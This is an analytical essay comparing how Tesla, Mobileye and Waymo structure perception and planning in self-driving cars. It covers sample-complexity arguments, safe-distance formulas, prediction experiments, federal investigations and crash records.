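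On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include supervised driving, and that Waymo has passed 200 million. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, the increase of nine million miles in 90 days is 100 miles per car per day, so all of it could be unsupervised. Even then, 10 million miles is too few to tell much about the death rate. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about 0.1 deaths per 10 million.

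Supervised driving provides far more miles but a less informative comparison. Elluswamy says that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. This figure measures the software and an attentive driver together, and drivers may take over in the situations where the software would otherwise crash. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete.

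### The federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating FSD's performance in glare, fog and dust since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

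NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023, when a Tesla hit a woman who had left her car to direct traffic after an earlier collision in the sun's glare (IT之家, *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入*, 2026). Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

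NHTSA was still collecting evidence in July. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the software version in each crash and for re-creations of what the car's screen would have displayed. The screen may help show what the network detected, but it has the same limitation as Tesla's other auxiliary outputs.

A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. It initially covered 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Stopping at a red light is easy to write as a rule, unlike the trade-off at the puddle. If the reports are correct, they suggest that a learned driving system also needs some fixed rules, although a rule doesn't help if the network misreads the light. In October 2026, NHTSA also began assessing a petition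 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes in that case.

### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026) gives the fullest account. The man walked from the right shoulder across the lanes towards the median. Dashcam video shows the Tesla travelling at about 70 mph (31 metres per second), then braking and steering left before its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle hit him afterwards.

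The driver told police that FSD was on, but by early November the California Highway Patrol had not released vehicle data to confirm it. The video doesn't show whether the software or the driver braked. At that speed a car needs about 70 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so the outcome depended on how early the man was visible and how soon the braking began.

An earlier crash shows why the missing data matters. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, and ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the car was using an automated driving feature. The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the feature, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Federal records list three more fatal crashes with Autopilot (Tesla's simpler system) or FSD engaged, but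 *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the public versions are redacted.

### Cameras or architecture

Even complete crash records would not isolate the effect of removing the object list, because Waymo's and Tesla's cars also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, drive without supervision and operate in selected cities. Cars with FSD have only cameras, and their owners use them almost anywhere.

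The visibility crashes may be due more to the cameras than to the network. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, before it adopted the single network, and NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". A modular car with the same cameras might have missed the same vehicles, and a single network could take radar as an input. Elluswamy says that people drive with their eyes and that cameras record enough information. That may be true in clear conditions, but if glare hides a car from every camera, no network can detect it from the video.

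Tesla can compare the two designs better than outsiders can, because it has run both on the same cars with the same cameras. It could publish crash rates and driver takeovers from just before and just after the switch, for the same models on the same kinds of road.

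## Mobileye: the argument for keeping perception and planning separate

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has kept the object list that Tesla removed. Amnon Shashua, its co-founder, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, have argued for this design since 2016.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) accept that the list loses information. In *Autonomous decisions*, they use the term "sensing state" for a broad object list that also covers road structure and drivable paths. They write that the sensing state adds bias, the error a system makes because its model of the world is too simple, but argue that it reduces variance, the error that comes from learning on a limited number of drives.

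### Why rare failures need so many examples

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) treat a driving system as a function that either succeeds or fails on each example. They ask how many examples a developer needs to reduce the failure probability to ε.

Even checking a finished system takes many examples. A system that fails with probability 2ε produces one failure in 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, the developer will probably see no failures and can't tell this system from one that fails half as often. For ε = 10⁻⁹, the check takes on the order of a billion examples, and training probably takes many more.

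Separate modules let the developer measure more frequent events instead. In the paper's example, the car fails to respond to another vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than other vehicles. Vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect, and unusual types of vehicle are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. If one example in 1,000 contains a vehicle in a dangerous position and the detector misses one vehicle in 1,000, the failure probability is at most one in a million. Thousands of examples are enough to estimate both rates.

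The same reasoning covers failures that require T events at once, such as a miss by the camera and a miss by the radar. If each event is at most c times as likely once the earlier ones have occurred, then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(event 1) × … × P(event T).

The paper uses a standard bound to convert this into a number of examples. If m examples contain no failures, the failure probability is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion examples. Testing the system as a whole takes 12 billion examples without a failure. If a failure requires three events and c = 1.1, each event needs a bound of about one in 1,100, and 18,000 examples without any of the events are enough. In general, the number of examples grows as 1/ε for the whole system and roughly as (1/ε)^(1/T) for T nearly independent events, so end-to-end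 training can need "exponentially" more examples in this sense.

### Failures that no module causes

The paper's bound for the full system has one more term, the probability that the car fails even though every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat such failures as beyond anyone's control, like a tyre explosion, and assume they are rare enough to ignore.

But this term also includes everything the object list leaves out. If the car misreads the situation at the crosswalk because no field records the pedestrian's wave, every module has still met its specification. To show that such failures happen less than once in a billion examples, the developer again needs billions of examples, because there are no smaller events to measure. The 2016 argument therefore depends on the list being adequate, which Tesla disputes.

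The assumption about dangerous positions can also fail, because a crash can put an unusual object directly in front of the car. The Cruise car's lidar could detect only a raised leg of the woman it had just hit. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) itself gives the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road.

### Object labels inside a single network

*Autonomous decisions* accepts that a single network can also learn from object labels, and describes one with separate outputs for the controls and the sensing state. A tractor at the roadside doesn't affect how the car should drive, so a network trained only on the controls learns almost nothing from it. A network that must also label the tractor can learn to recognise tractors when they appear in the lane.

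This fits the results from PARA-Drive, whose planner did worse when trained without such auxiliary tasks. *Driving The Long Tail* lists both pretraining and auxiliary tasks among the methods that strengthen the training signal. The difference in training data therefore mostly disappears once a single network is trained on the same labels.

The two designs still have to be checked differently. In a pipeline, the planner bases its decision on the object list, so the rate of missed cars helps to bound the rate of crashes. In a network that outputs both a list and a driving decision, as with Tesla's auxiliary outputs, the braking can be wrong even when the list is correct. A developer therefore has to test the braking directly, which again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

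Results from general learning theory suggest that the exponential gap comes from the independence assumption, not from labelling intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer in a series of steps, as language models do. When the training data include labels for every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. When only the final answer is labelled, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where learning to predict the final answer takes no examples but learning the steps takes many, because every version of the steps leads to the same answer. Similarly, a car doesn't need to tell a van from a lorry if it would stop behind either.

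### Rare scenes and noisy labels

In a newer argument, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that a driver often has several acceptable choices, but a recording contains only one. Common scenes therefore keep pushing the network in random directions. Over T training steps, the signal from a scene with probability p grows as pT, while the noise from common scenes grows as √T. A scene that is ten times rarer thus needs 100 times as many steps to stand out from the noise.

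When many kinds of scene are very rare, the error can fall as slowly as T^−0.1. Reducing it a hundredfold then takes 10²⁰ times as much data. The essay supports this exponent by citing the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which it says has an exponent below 0.1. The Chinchilla researchers estimated the exponent for data at about 0.28, which would require about 14 million times as much data. That is a lot of driving but, unlike 10²⁰ times as much, not impossible.

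The proof covers a simple network with one hidden layer, and the essay says that it "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work". It still gives a good reason to train on object labels, because a cyclist's position has one correct value, while more than one decision about overtaking may be right.

### A safe distance computed from the list

A readable object list also makes it possible to check the planner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for driving carefully enough never to cause a crash.

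The simplest rule sets the distance to a car ahead. It assumes that the front car may suddenly brake at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time t, and then brakes at b_min or harder. With speeds v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front car, the minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with t = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and 22²/8 = 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

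Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake as described. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distances with a theorem prover and extended the proof to working code.

The distance depends heavily on the values chosen. A response time of 0.2 seconds reduces it to 31 metres. Assuming the front car can stop instantly raises it to 81.5 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

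### When the list is wrong

The formula uses the two speeds and the gap between the cars, all of which come from the object list and the rear car's own sensors. If the list omits the front car, there is no gap to check. If the rear car then continues at 20 metres per second while the front car brakes to a stop 81.5 metres from where the rear car started, they will collide after about four seconds. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a car that perception has missed.

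The guarantee also fails on ice, where a car can brake at only about 1 metre per second squared, far below the assumed 4. The RSS paper allows different values for wet or icy roads, but perception then has to report the ice.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that missed objects are the main safety concern, since a false detection usually causes only an uncomfortable ride. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take false detections more seriously, because hard braking at high speed can be dangerous when another car is close behind.

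### Independent perception channels

Mobileye guards against missed objects by building several perception systems. In the 2017 design, three systems each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it at once.

Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and a second miss is at most c times as likely once the first has occurred. There are three pairs of systems, so the probability that at least two miss the danger is at most 3cp². False alarms have the same bound, which gives 6cp² in total. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1.1, this is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Developers could then test each system over roughly 10⁵ hours of driving instead of 10⁹.

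The result depends on c. Suppose a second system misses 1 in 100 of the dangers that the first one misses. Then c = 0.01/10⁻⁵ = 1,000 and the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target. A test of 10⁵ hours would not reveal the problem, because each system would miss only about one danger in that time. Measuring how often two systems fail together takes roughly as much driving as the method was meant to avoid.

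Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing how sensors fail. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, and the bound treats these errors separately. This argument is plausible for weather but less convincing for a type of vehicle that is absent from every system's training data. Extra channels also don't help with faults further down the pipeline, such as the wrong path predictions in the Uber crash.

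Mobileye later described two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety, experience counts*, combining all the sensors makes driving more comfortable but is bad for safety.

The 2024 talk *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* gives a further reason to train the channels separately. It considers three sensors that each give a wrong answer with probability ε, two of which are easy to learn from and one hard. A network that receives all three soon learns to use the easy sensors. The hard sensor then matters only when those two disagree, in about 2ε of the examples, so the network gets very little training on it. According to the talk's theorem, the network's error stays at ε for 1/ε times as long as the hard sensor would take to learn on its own. Training the sensors separately and taking a majority vote gives an error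 of about 3ε². With ε = 0.001, that is three in a million instead of one in a thousand. However, the theorem covers only an artificial example with five inputs. A separate training target for each sensor might also solve the problem within one network.

A majority vote doesn't work for questions such as where the lane is, because three systems can give three different answers. Mobileye instead uses a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that accepts or rejects it, and a fallback that replaces a rejected answer. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, so the error is again proportional to ε² if failures are independent.

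### Transparency and control

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argue that a single network is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-driving, partly because the public should be able to influence how cars balance safety against delay. On a residential street lined with parked cars, driving slowly protects a child who runs out but holds up traffic. RSS expresses this tradeoff as a readable number, the highest speed at which the car assumes a hidden pedestrian might emerge. Regulators could set that number, whereas with a single network they can only test how the car behaves.

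This is a good argument for explicit rules, but an object list doesn't make a learned planner transparent. PlanT 2.0, for example, unexpectedly relied on its car's heading.

The essay also says developers must be able to fix a repeatable mistake without making the system worse elsewhere. Separate modules help because engineers can retest the module they changed. However, a retrained detector can make new mistakes, and the planner may react badly to them.

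The essay expressed doubt that a single network could get far beyond a few hours between failures. Its estimate for Tesla, based on a live demonstration, was about one hour. In 2024, *Autonomous decisions* used a public tracker to put the figure at about ten hours, and gave Mobileye's target as 10⁷ hours. Tesla has since given rides without safety monitors, which suggests the doubt was too strong. But even if all of Tesla's 10 million reported miles were unsupervised, they would amount to about 330,000 hours at 30 mph, far too few to demonstrate 10⁷ hours between failures.

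### How far Mobileye has moved

Mobileye calls its design a compound AI system, meaning several specialised models and algorithms that work together. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes it as a blend of "flexible end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms", in which sensing, planning and acting are separate.

Much of the learning now happens in large networks on either side of the interface. The 2024 talk describes a single Transformer that replaces the separate steps of detecting objects in each image, grouping the detections and converting them to three dimensions. It takes 32 camera images and still outputs an object list, with every object's position, velocity, dimensions and type.

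The same network has an extra output that produces control commands directly. Mobileye treats this output as a redundant component that may fail fairly often. It could respond to something that the object list has no field for, such as a gesture. But it shares layers with the object detector, so both may miss the same thing, which makes it less useful as an independent backup.

Mobileye has also changed its planning. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company trains its planner by reinforcement learning among many simulated road users, much as GIGAFLOW does. Shashua said Mobileye could run a billion hours of training overnight. A fast layer handles steering and braking, while a slower one interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer signalling a car to wait. The slow layer changes the planner's priorities,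 for example by making it more likely to yield, but doesn't steer the car itself. This gives the planner some of the context that an object list omits.

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor, an AI agent that searches for repeatable failures. In one example, it tests whether a detector misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It finds or generates similar images, checks whether the failure recurs, and uses the images for further training. Meteor resembles Tesla's data selection more than the 2016 theory, and it addresses rare perception failures, which also occur in modular designs.

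By 2026, then, Mobileye was using end-to-end training within perception and large-scale learning in planning, but it still kept a readable interface between them.

### Mobileye's commercial interest

The essays also promote Mobileye's products. The company sells to many carmakers, and in its 2024 talk it described using one large network to train smaller ones for different products. Its EyeQ6 High chip is rated at 34 trillion operations a second, compared with 275 trillion for NVIDIA's Orin. Small, efficient modules suit the EyeQ6 High better than a single huge network would. Shashua led the company while he wrote the essays. Chen (2026), in *Mobileye founder Amnon Shashua to step down as CEO*, reported that Shashua would step down once the company had appointed a successor.

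This is a reason to be careful with the assumptions, especially the value of c, for which the 2017 paper and the 2024 talk give no measurement. It doesn't affect the mathematics, which anyone can check. Formal rules don't guarantee good driving, however. MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* recounts that a Mobileye car ran a red light in a 2018 demonstration for Israeli television journalists.

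A clear interface between perception and planning can also hurt Mobileye, because it lets a carmaker buy the two from different suppliers. Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* identifies this as a threat to Mobileye's business of selling a complete system.

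## Waymo: learned features and object lists side by side

Waymo gives its planner both an object list and learned features. Mobileye's planner works from a readable object list, while Tesla's network steers without one. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving is not a task where "you can just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough to do it well.

One way to test this claim is to give learned features to a model that already receives the usual fields and see whether it improves. Waymo researchers did this in 2024 for the prediction step.

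### MoST: a vector for whatever the lidar hits

*MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) builds on Wayformer, a Transformer that predicts where road users will go. Wayformer's tokens describe the boxes and speeds of road users, the road map and the traffic lights. *MoST* keeps all of these and adds tokens computed from sensor data.

Their method first splits the lidar point cloud into three kinds of element. Points inside a detected road user's box form an "agent". The method divides the ground into tiles of 10 by 10 metres and groups the remaining points with their neighbours into "open-set objects", which need no class. The child beside the van, who had no record in the object list, would still form an open-set object. The plastic bag would too, and the predictor would have to learn to disregard it.

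The method then computes a vector for each element. A network pre-trained on general images turns every camera image into a grid of learned features. The calibration between lidar and cameras matches each lidar point to a place in the grid, and the method averages the image features of all points in an element. It adds encodings of the points' positions and the element's box to this average, along with a marker for the time step. Attention then mixes information across the 11 frames of the past second and across elements, and a final average over time leaves one vector per element.

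There are at most 128 agents, 384 open-set objects and 256 ground tiles, or 768 vectors in all. These vectors summarise up to 65,536 lidar points and the images from eight cameras. Wayformer processes the vectors together with its usual tokens and predicts the next eight seconds.

These vectors can hold information that the object list omits, such as ice on a ground tile or the pedestrian's wave, though the averaging may lose the wave. The best-performing image network outputs a grid of 64 by 64 cells. If a camera covers 50 degrees, one cell is about 0.6 metres wide at the pedestrian's distance of 44 metres, so the whole pedestrian fills about three cells. Mu and colleagues mention pose and gaze as reasons for using sensor data, but did not test whether the vectors capture either.

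### What the vectors added

The table shows results on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. Soft mAP is a score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how much confidence the model gives to the right path.

| Input to the predictor | Error | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, map and traffic lights (Wayformer) | 0.583 m | 0.411 |
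| The same, plus lidar features | 0.549 m | 0.421 |
| The same, plus camera features | 0.548 m | 0.427 |
| The same, plus both | 0.548 m | 0.432 |
| Both, without open-set objects | 0.565 m | 0.411 |
| Both, without agents | 0.552 m | 0.427 |
| Both, without ground tiles | 0.551 m | 0.424 |
| Both, over a full second instead of one frame | 0.549 m | 0.438 |

The full version reduced the error by 6% and raised soft mAP by 6.6%. Another variant reduced the error by 10.3% but raised soft mAP by only 2.4%.

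Some of the gain did not require sensor data. A Wayformer that combined three decoders, the parts of the network that generate paths, reached an error of 0.549 metres using only boxes and the map. Adding camera features to this stronger model cut its error by only 2% but still raised soft mAP by 4%.

Without the open-set objects, soft mAP was no better than with boxes alone, whereas removing the vectors for detected road users lowered it much less. Mu and colleagues suggest that a box is usually enough to predict how a road user will move, and that a scene contains few road users. In one of their examples, the model used the features to rule out a path that would have taken a turning car into a wall. In another, a car entered a plaza that was missing from the map, and the model predicted that it would follow an arrow painted on the ground.

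This is good evidence that an object list leaves out useful information, as Dolgov argues. It supports describing walls and road markings more strongly than it supports adding detail about pedestrians already on the list. The gain was larger in the 4,024 scenes that Mu and colleagues selected as hard, where the features raised soft mAP by 12%.

Splitting the scene into objects helped even though nobody chose the fields used to describe them. Replacing the object-based version with a regular grid of image features, with 256 vectors per camera, lowered soft mAP from 0.432 to 0.426. For eight cameras, the grid has 2,048 vectors, more than twice MoST's maximum.

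### Deleting boxes and roads

To simulate perception failures, Mu and colleagues randomly deleted a share of the road users' boxes. In a separate test, they deleted segments of the road map. The table gives soft mAP.

| Share deleted | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users' boxes | 0.440 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.416 |
| Road map segments | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.401 | 0.350 |

MoST matched Wayformer's score of 0.412 even with half the boxes deleted. Wayformer's score apparently comes from a test with every box in place. The paper gives no scores for Wayformer with boxes deleted, so we can't tell how much of MoST's robustness comes from the sensor features. A predictor may simply not need most of the other cars' boxes.

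Deleting boxes at random is also milder than real detector failure. It removes the boxes of cars in plain view, whose lidar points and pixels presumably remained available as open-set objects. Real detectors tend to miss objects that are distant, hidden or unusual, and distant or hidden objects have few lidar points from which to compute a vector.

The model depended much more on the map. Deleting half of it lowered the score by 20%, despite the camera's view of the road.

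### From EMMA to the Waymo Foundation Model

Also in 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a research model much closer to single-network driving. EMMA builds on Gemini, Google's general model for text and images, and maps camera images directly to a planned path. It can also output objects and road elements. According to Understanding AI, such models handle complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than traditional modular systems.

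EMMA judged positions in space poorly and needed a lot of computation. Generating an answer token by token can also take a long and unpredictable time, which is dangerous if a child steps out from behind a van. Dolgov said such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* presented the system behind its robotaxis, the Waymo Foundation Model. It has three parts:

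- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It is built for fast reactions, and outputs objects and learned features.
- The driving VLM (vision-language model) interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
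- The world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. It also produces maps and signals for checking the trajectory.

Learned features connect the three parts, so Waymo can train them end to end without using a single network to drive. The diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the encoder passing both objects and features to the decoder, whereas PARA-Drive's planner received only features.

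Waymo has not published how the encoder describes each object. Understanding AI suspects that it works much like MoST.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. The student in the car has the same three-part structure as its teacher. Waymo also adapts the same foundation model into a simulator and a "Critic", which evaluates how well the car drives.

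### Three uses for the explicit objects

If the learned features contain more than the object list, the list may seem redundant. Waymo gives three reasons for keeping it.

An object list lets the car check a trajectory before following it. In the street scene, a car that stays on its line at 10 metres per second draws level with the cyclist after about 3.7 seconds. The car's right side is then 0.95 metres from its centre line and the cyclist's left edge is 1.7 metres from that line, which leaves a gap of 0.75 metres. A rule that requires a gap of at least one metre would reject the trajectory. Nobody could write this rule for a learned vector, because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning and can change whenever Waymo retrains the model.

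The object list also reduces the computation needed for simulation, because moving an object means changing only a few numbers, as in the tests of PlanT 2.0. But a driver model that also uses learned features needs those features in the simulator, and an object's box doesn't supply them. Waymo can therefore generate artificial camera and lidar data from the structured scene, with text prompts to set the weather and time of day. This is more realistic than editing the list alone but takes more computation. The generated images would presumably show a pedestrian waving only if the scene description or the prompt included it.

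The third use is feedback for training. The Critic can calculate from explicit objects whether the car hit something or came too close, and reinforcement learning can use the result as a reward. When the Critic flags poor driving in a real drive, Waymo generates a better alternative as training data, then tests the improved model in the simulator.

The Critic could share the driver's errors, since Waymo builds both from the same foundation model. If neither detects a pedestrian in a recording, the Critic may rate a near miss as good driving. This is less of a problem in simulation, because the simulator has the true positions of objects.

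### What the validation layer can catch

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Srikanth Thirumalai wrote in August 2026, argues against pure single-network driving. Its main objection is that engineers can't easily find out how a network that turns pixels into steering commands reached a decision. Thirumalai also told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't go back and try again.

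The essay is just as critical of the old modular pipeline, which it calls "modular spaghetti". That pipeline has separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo prefers a few large models and a validation layer that checks every trajectory they propose against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo describes the layer as independent but also AI-based, using reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". The more the layer relies on learned judgment, the more the black-box objection applies to it too.

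The validation layer's independence also depends on where its input comes from. Waymo says that the explicit objects support validation and that the world decoder produces signals for it, so at least some of the layer's information seems to come from the model it checks. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer also has its own perception.

If the layer uses only the encoder's object list, it can still catch many planning errors. For example, if the cyclist is on the list but the decoder plans a path through the cyclist, the layer can calculate the overlap and reject the path. But like Mobileye's formal safe distances, it adds no protection for the child who is missing from the list. The decoder may still avoid the child using its learned features.

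A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the decoder proposes a dangerous trajectory, s the share of those cases in which the endangered person is missing from the list, and m the probability that the layer misses a danger when the person is listed. The probability that a dangerous trajectory gets through is

q × (s + (1 − s) × m).

Suppose q is 1 in 100,000 and m is 1 in 1,000. If the list is always complete, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 100 million cases. If the person is missing in just 1% of the dangerous cases, this rises to about once in 9 million. If the person is missing in half of them, it rises to once in 200,000, so the layer only halves the risk.

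The layer can also fail when a prediction is wrong. In the 2023 collisions with the towed pickup truck, a check that used the same mistaken prediction would have approved the path.

Waymo could reduce the problem by giving the layer raw lidar points or a separately trained detector. It may already do so. Outsiders can't judge how much the layer helps without knowing what inputs it uses, how often it intervenes, and how often it is right.

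The evidence against single-network driving has a similar gap. Waymo reports that pure end-to-end systems failed to meet its safety bar but gives no failure rates. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing.

### The crash record

Waymo's driving record is much better documented than its validation layer. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

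| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. It had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for humans. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, with 88 for Waymo and 169 expected for humans.

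The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. It doesn't add one for serious injuries, which could only raise the human figure.

The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars alone explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. There isn't yet enough mileage to compare deaths separately, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

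This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same streets. But it provides very little evidence about learned features or object lists, because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with cars that use a different architecture. The figures also pool every software release, including those from before the December 2025 description, and reflect the effects of lidar, radar, detailed maps, remote staff and cautious driving.

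A comparison with Tesla would be more relevant. Tesla's reported 10 million autonomous miles are too few to compare serious crashes, since only about 0.1 would be expected at Waymo's rate. They could be enough to compare injury crashes if all the miles were unsupervised and Tesla counted crashes in the same way. About 7 injury crashes would be expected at Waymo's rate and about 38 at the human rate.

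Location would matter too, because the human rate for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in Austin, where Waymo's rate is 0.52 per million miles and the human rate is 3.25. Comparing Tesla's rate there with Waymo's would largely remove the difference in streets, but not the differences in sensors and maps.

### Construction zones on freeways

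Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, where its cars repeatedly made the same kind of mistake in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes the sequence of events.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more events followed there on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 driving systems. The recall filing mentions no collisions.

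It says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The update addresses both problems and makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

A construction zone is hard to represent in an object list because its meaning depends on how objects relate to each other. The list could place every cone correctly without recording that the lane behind them is closed. Learned features could represent the whole arrangement, or each lane could have a "closed" field, but either way the model has to learn to recognise a closure. PlanT 2.0 received exact cone positions and still learned the wrong response to them. Detailed maps can make this harder because the stored map still shows the lane as open. MoST's test with missing map segments didn't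 cover this problem, because it removed roads from the map rather than wrongly marking them as usable.

The validation layer evidently did not prevent these events, but the filing doesn't mention the layer. A path between two cones doesn't violate any physical limits and may be clear of obstacles, so the layer would have needed a record that the lane was closed to reject it. The layer might also have had that record and accepted the path as less dangerous than the other hazard.

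A recall two months earlier concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down without stopping after detecting a lane possibly too flooded to cross. The information had reached the software, but the response was wrong. A richer description of the water might have helped the car judge its depth, but the filing doesn't identify a lack of detail as the problem.

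These failures could also happen with a single network trained on too few examples of closed lanes, or with a conventional pipeline that lacks the necessary rule, so they aren't evidence against Waymo's hybrid design in particular.

### How different Waymo and Tesla are

Understanding AI argues that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve exaggerate their differences. All three train large networks end to end. Without the sensor fusion encoder, the system in Waymo's diagram would be very similar to the other two, and Waymo could remove the encoder if it stopped being useful.

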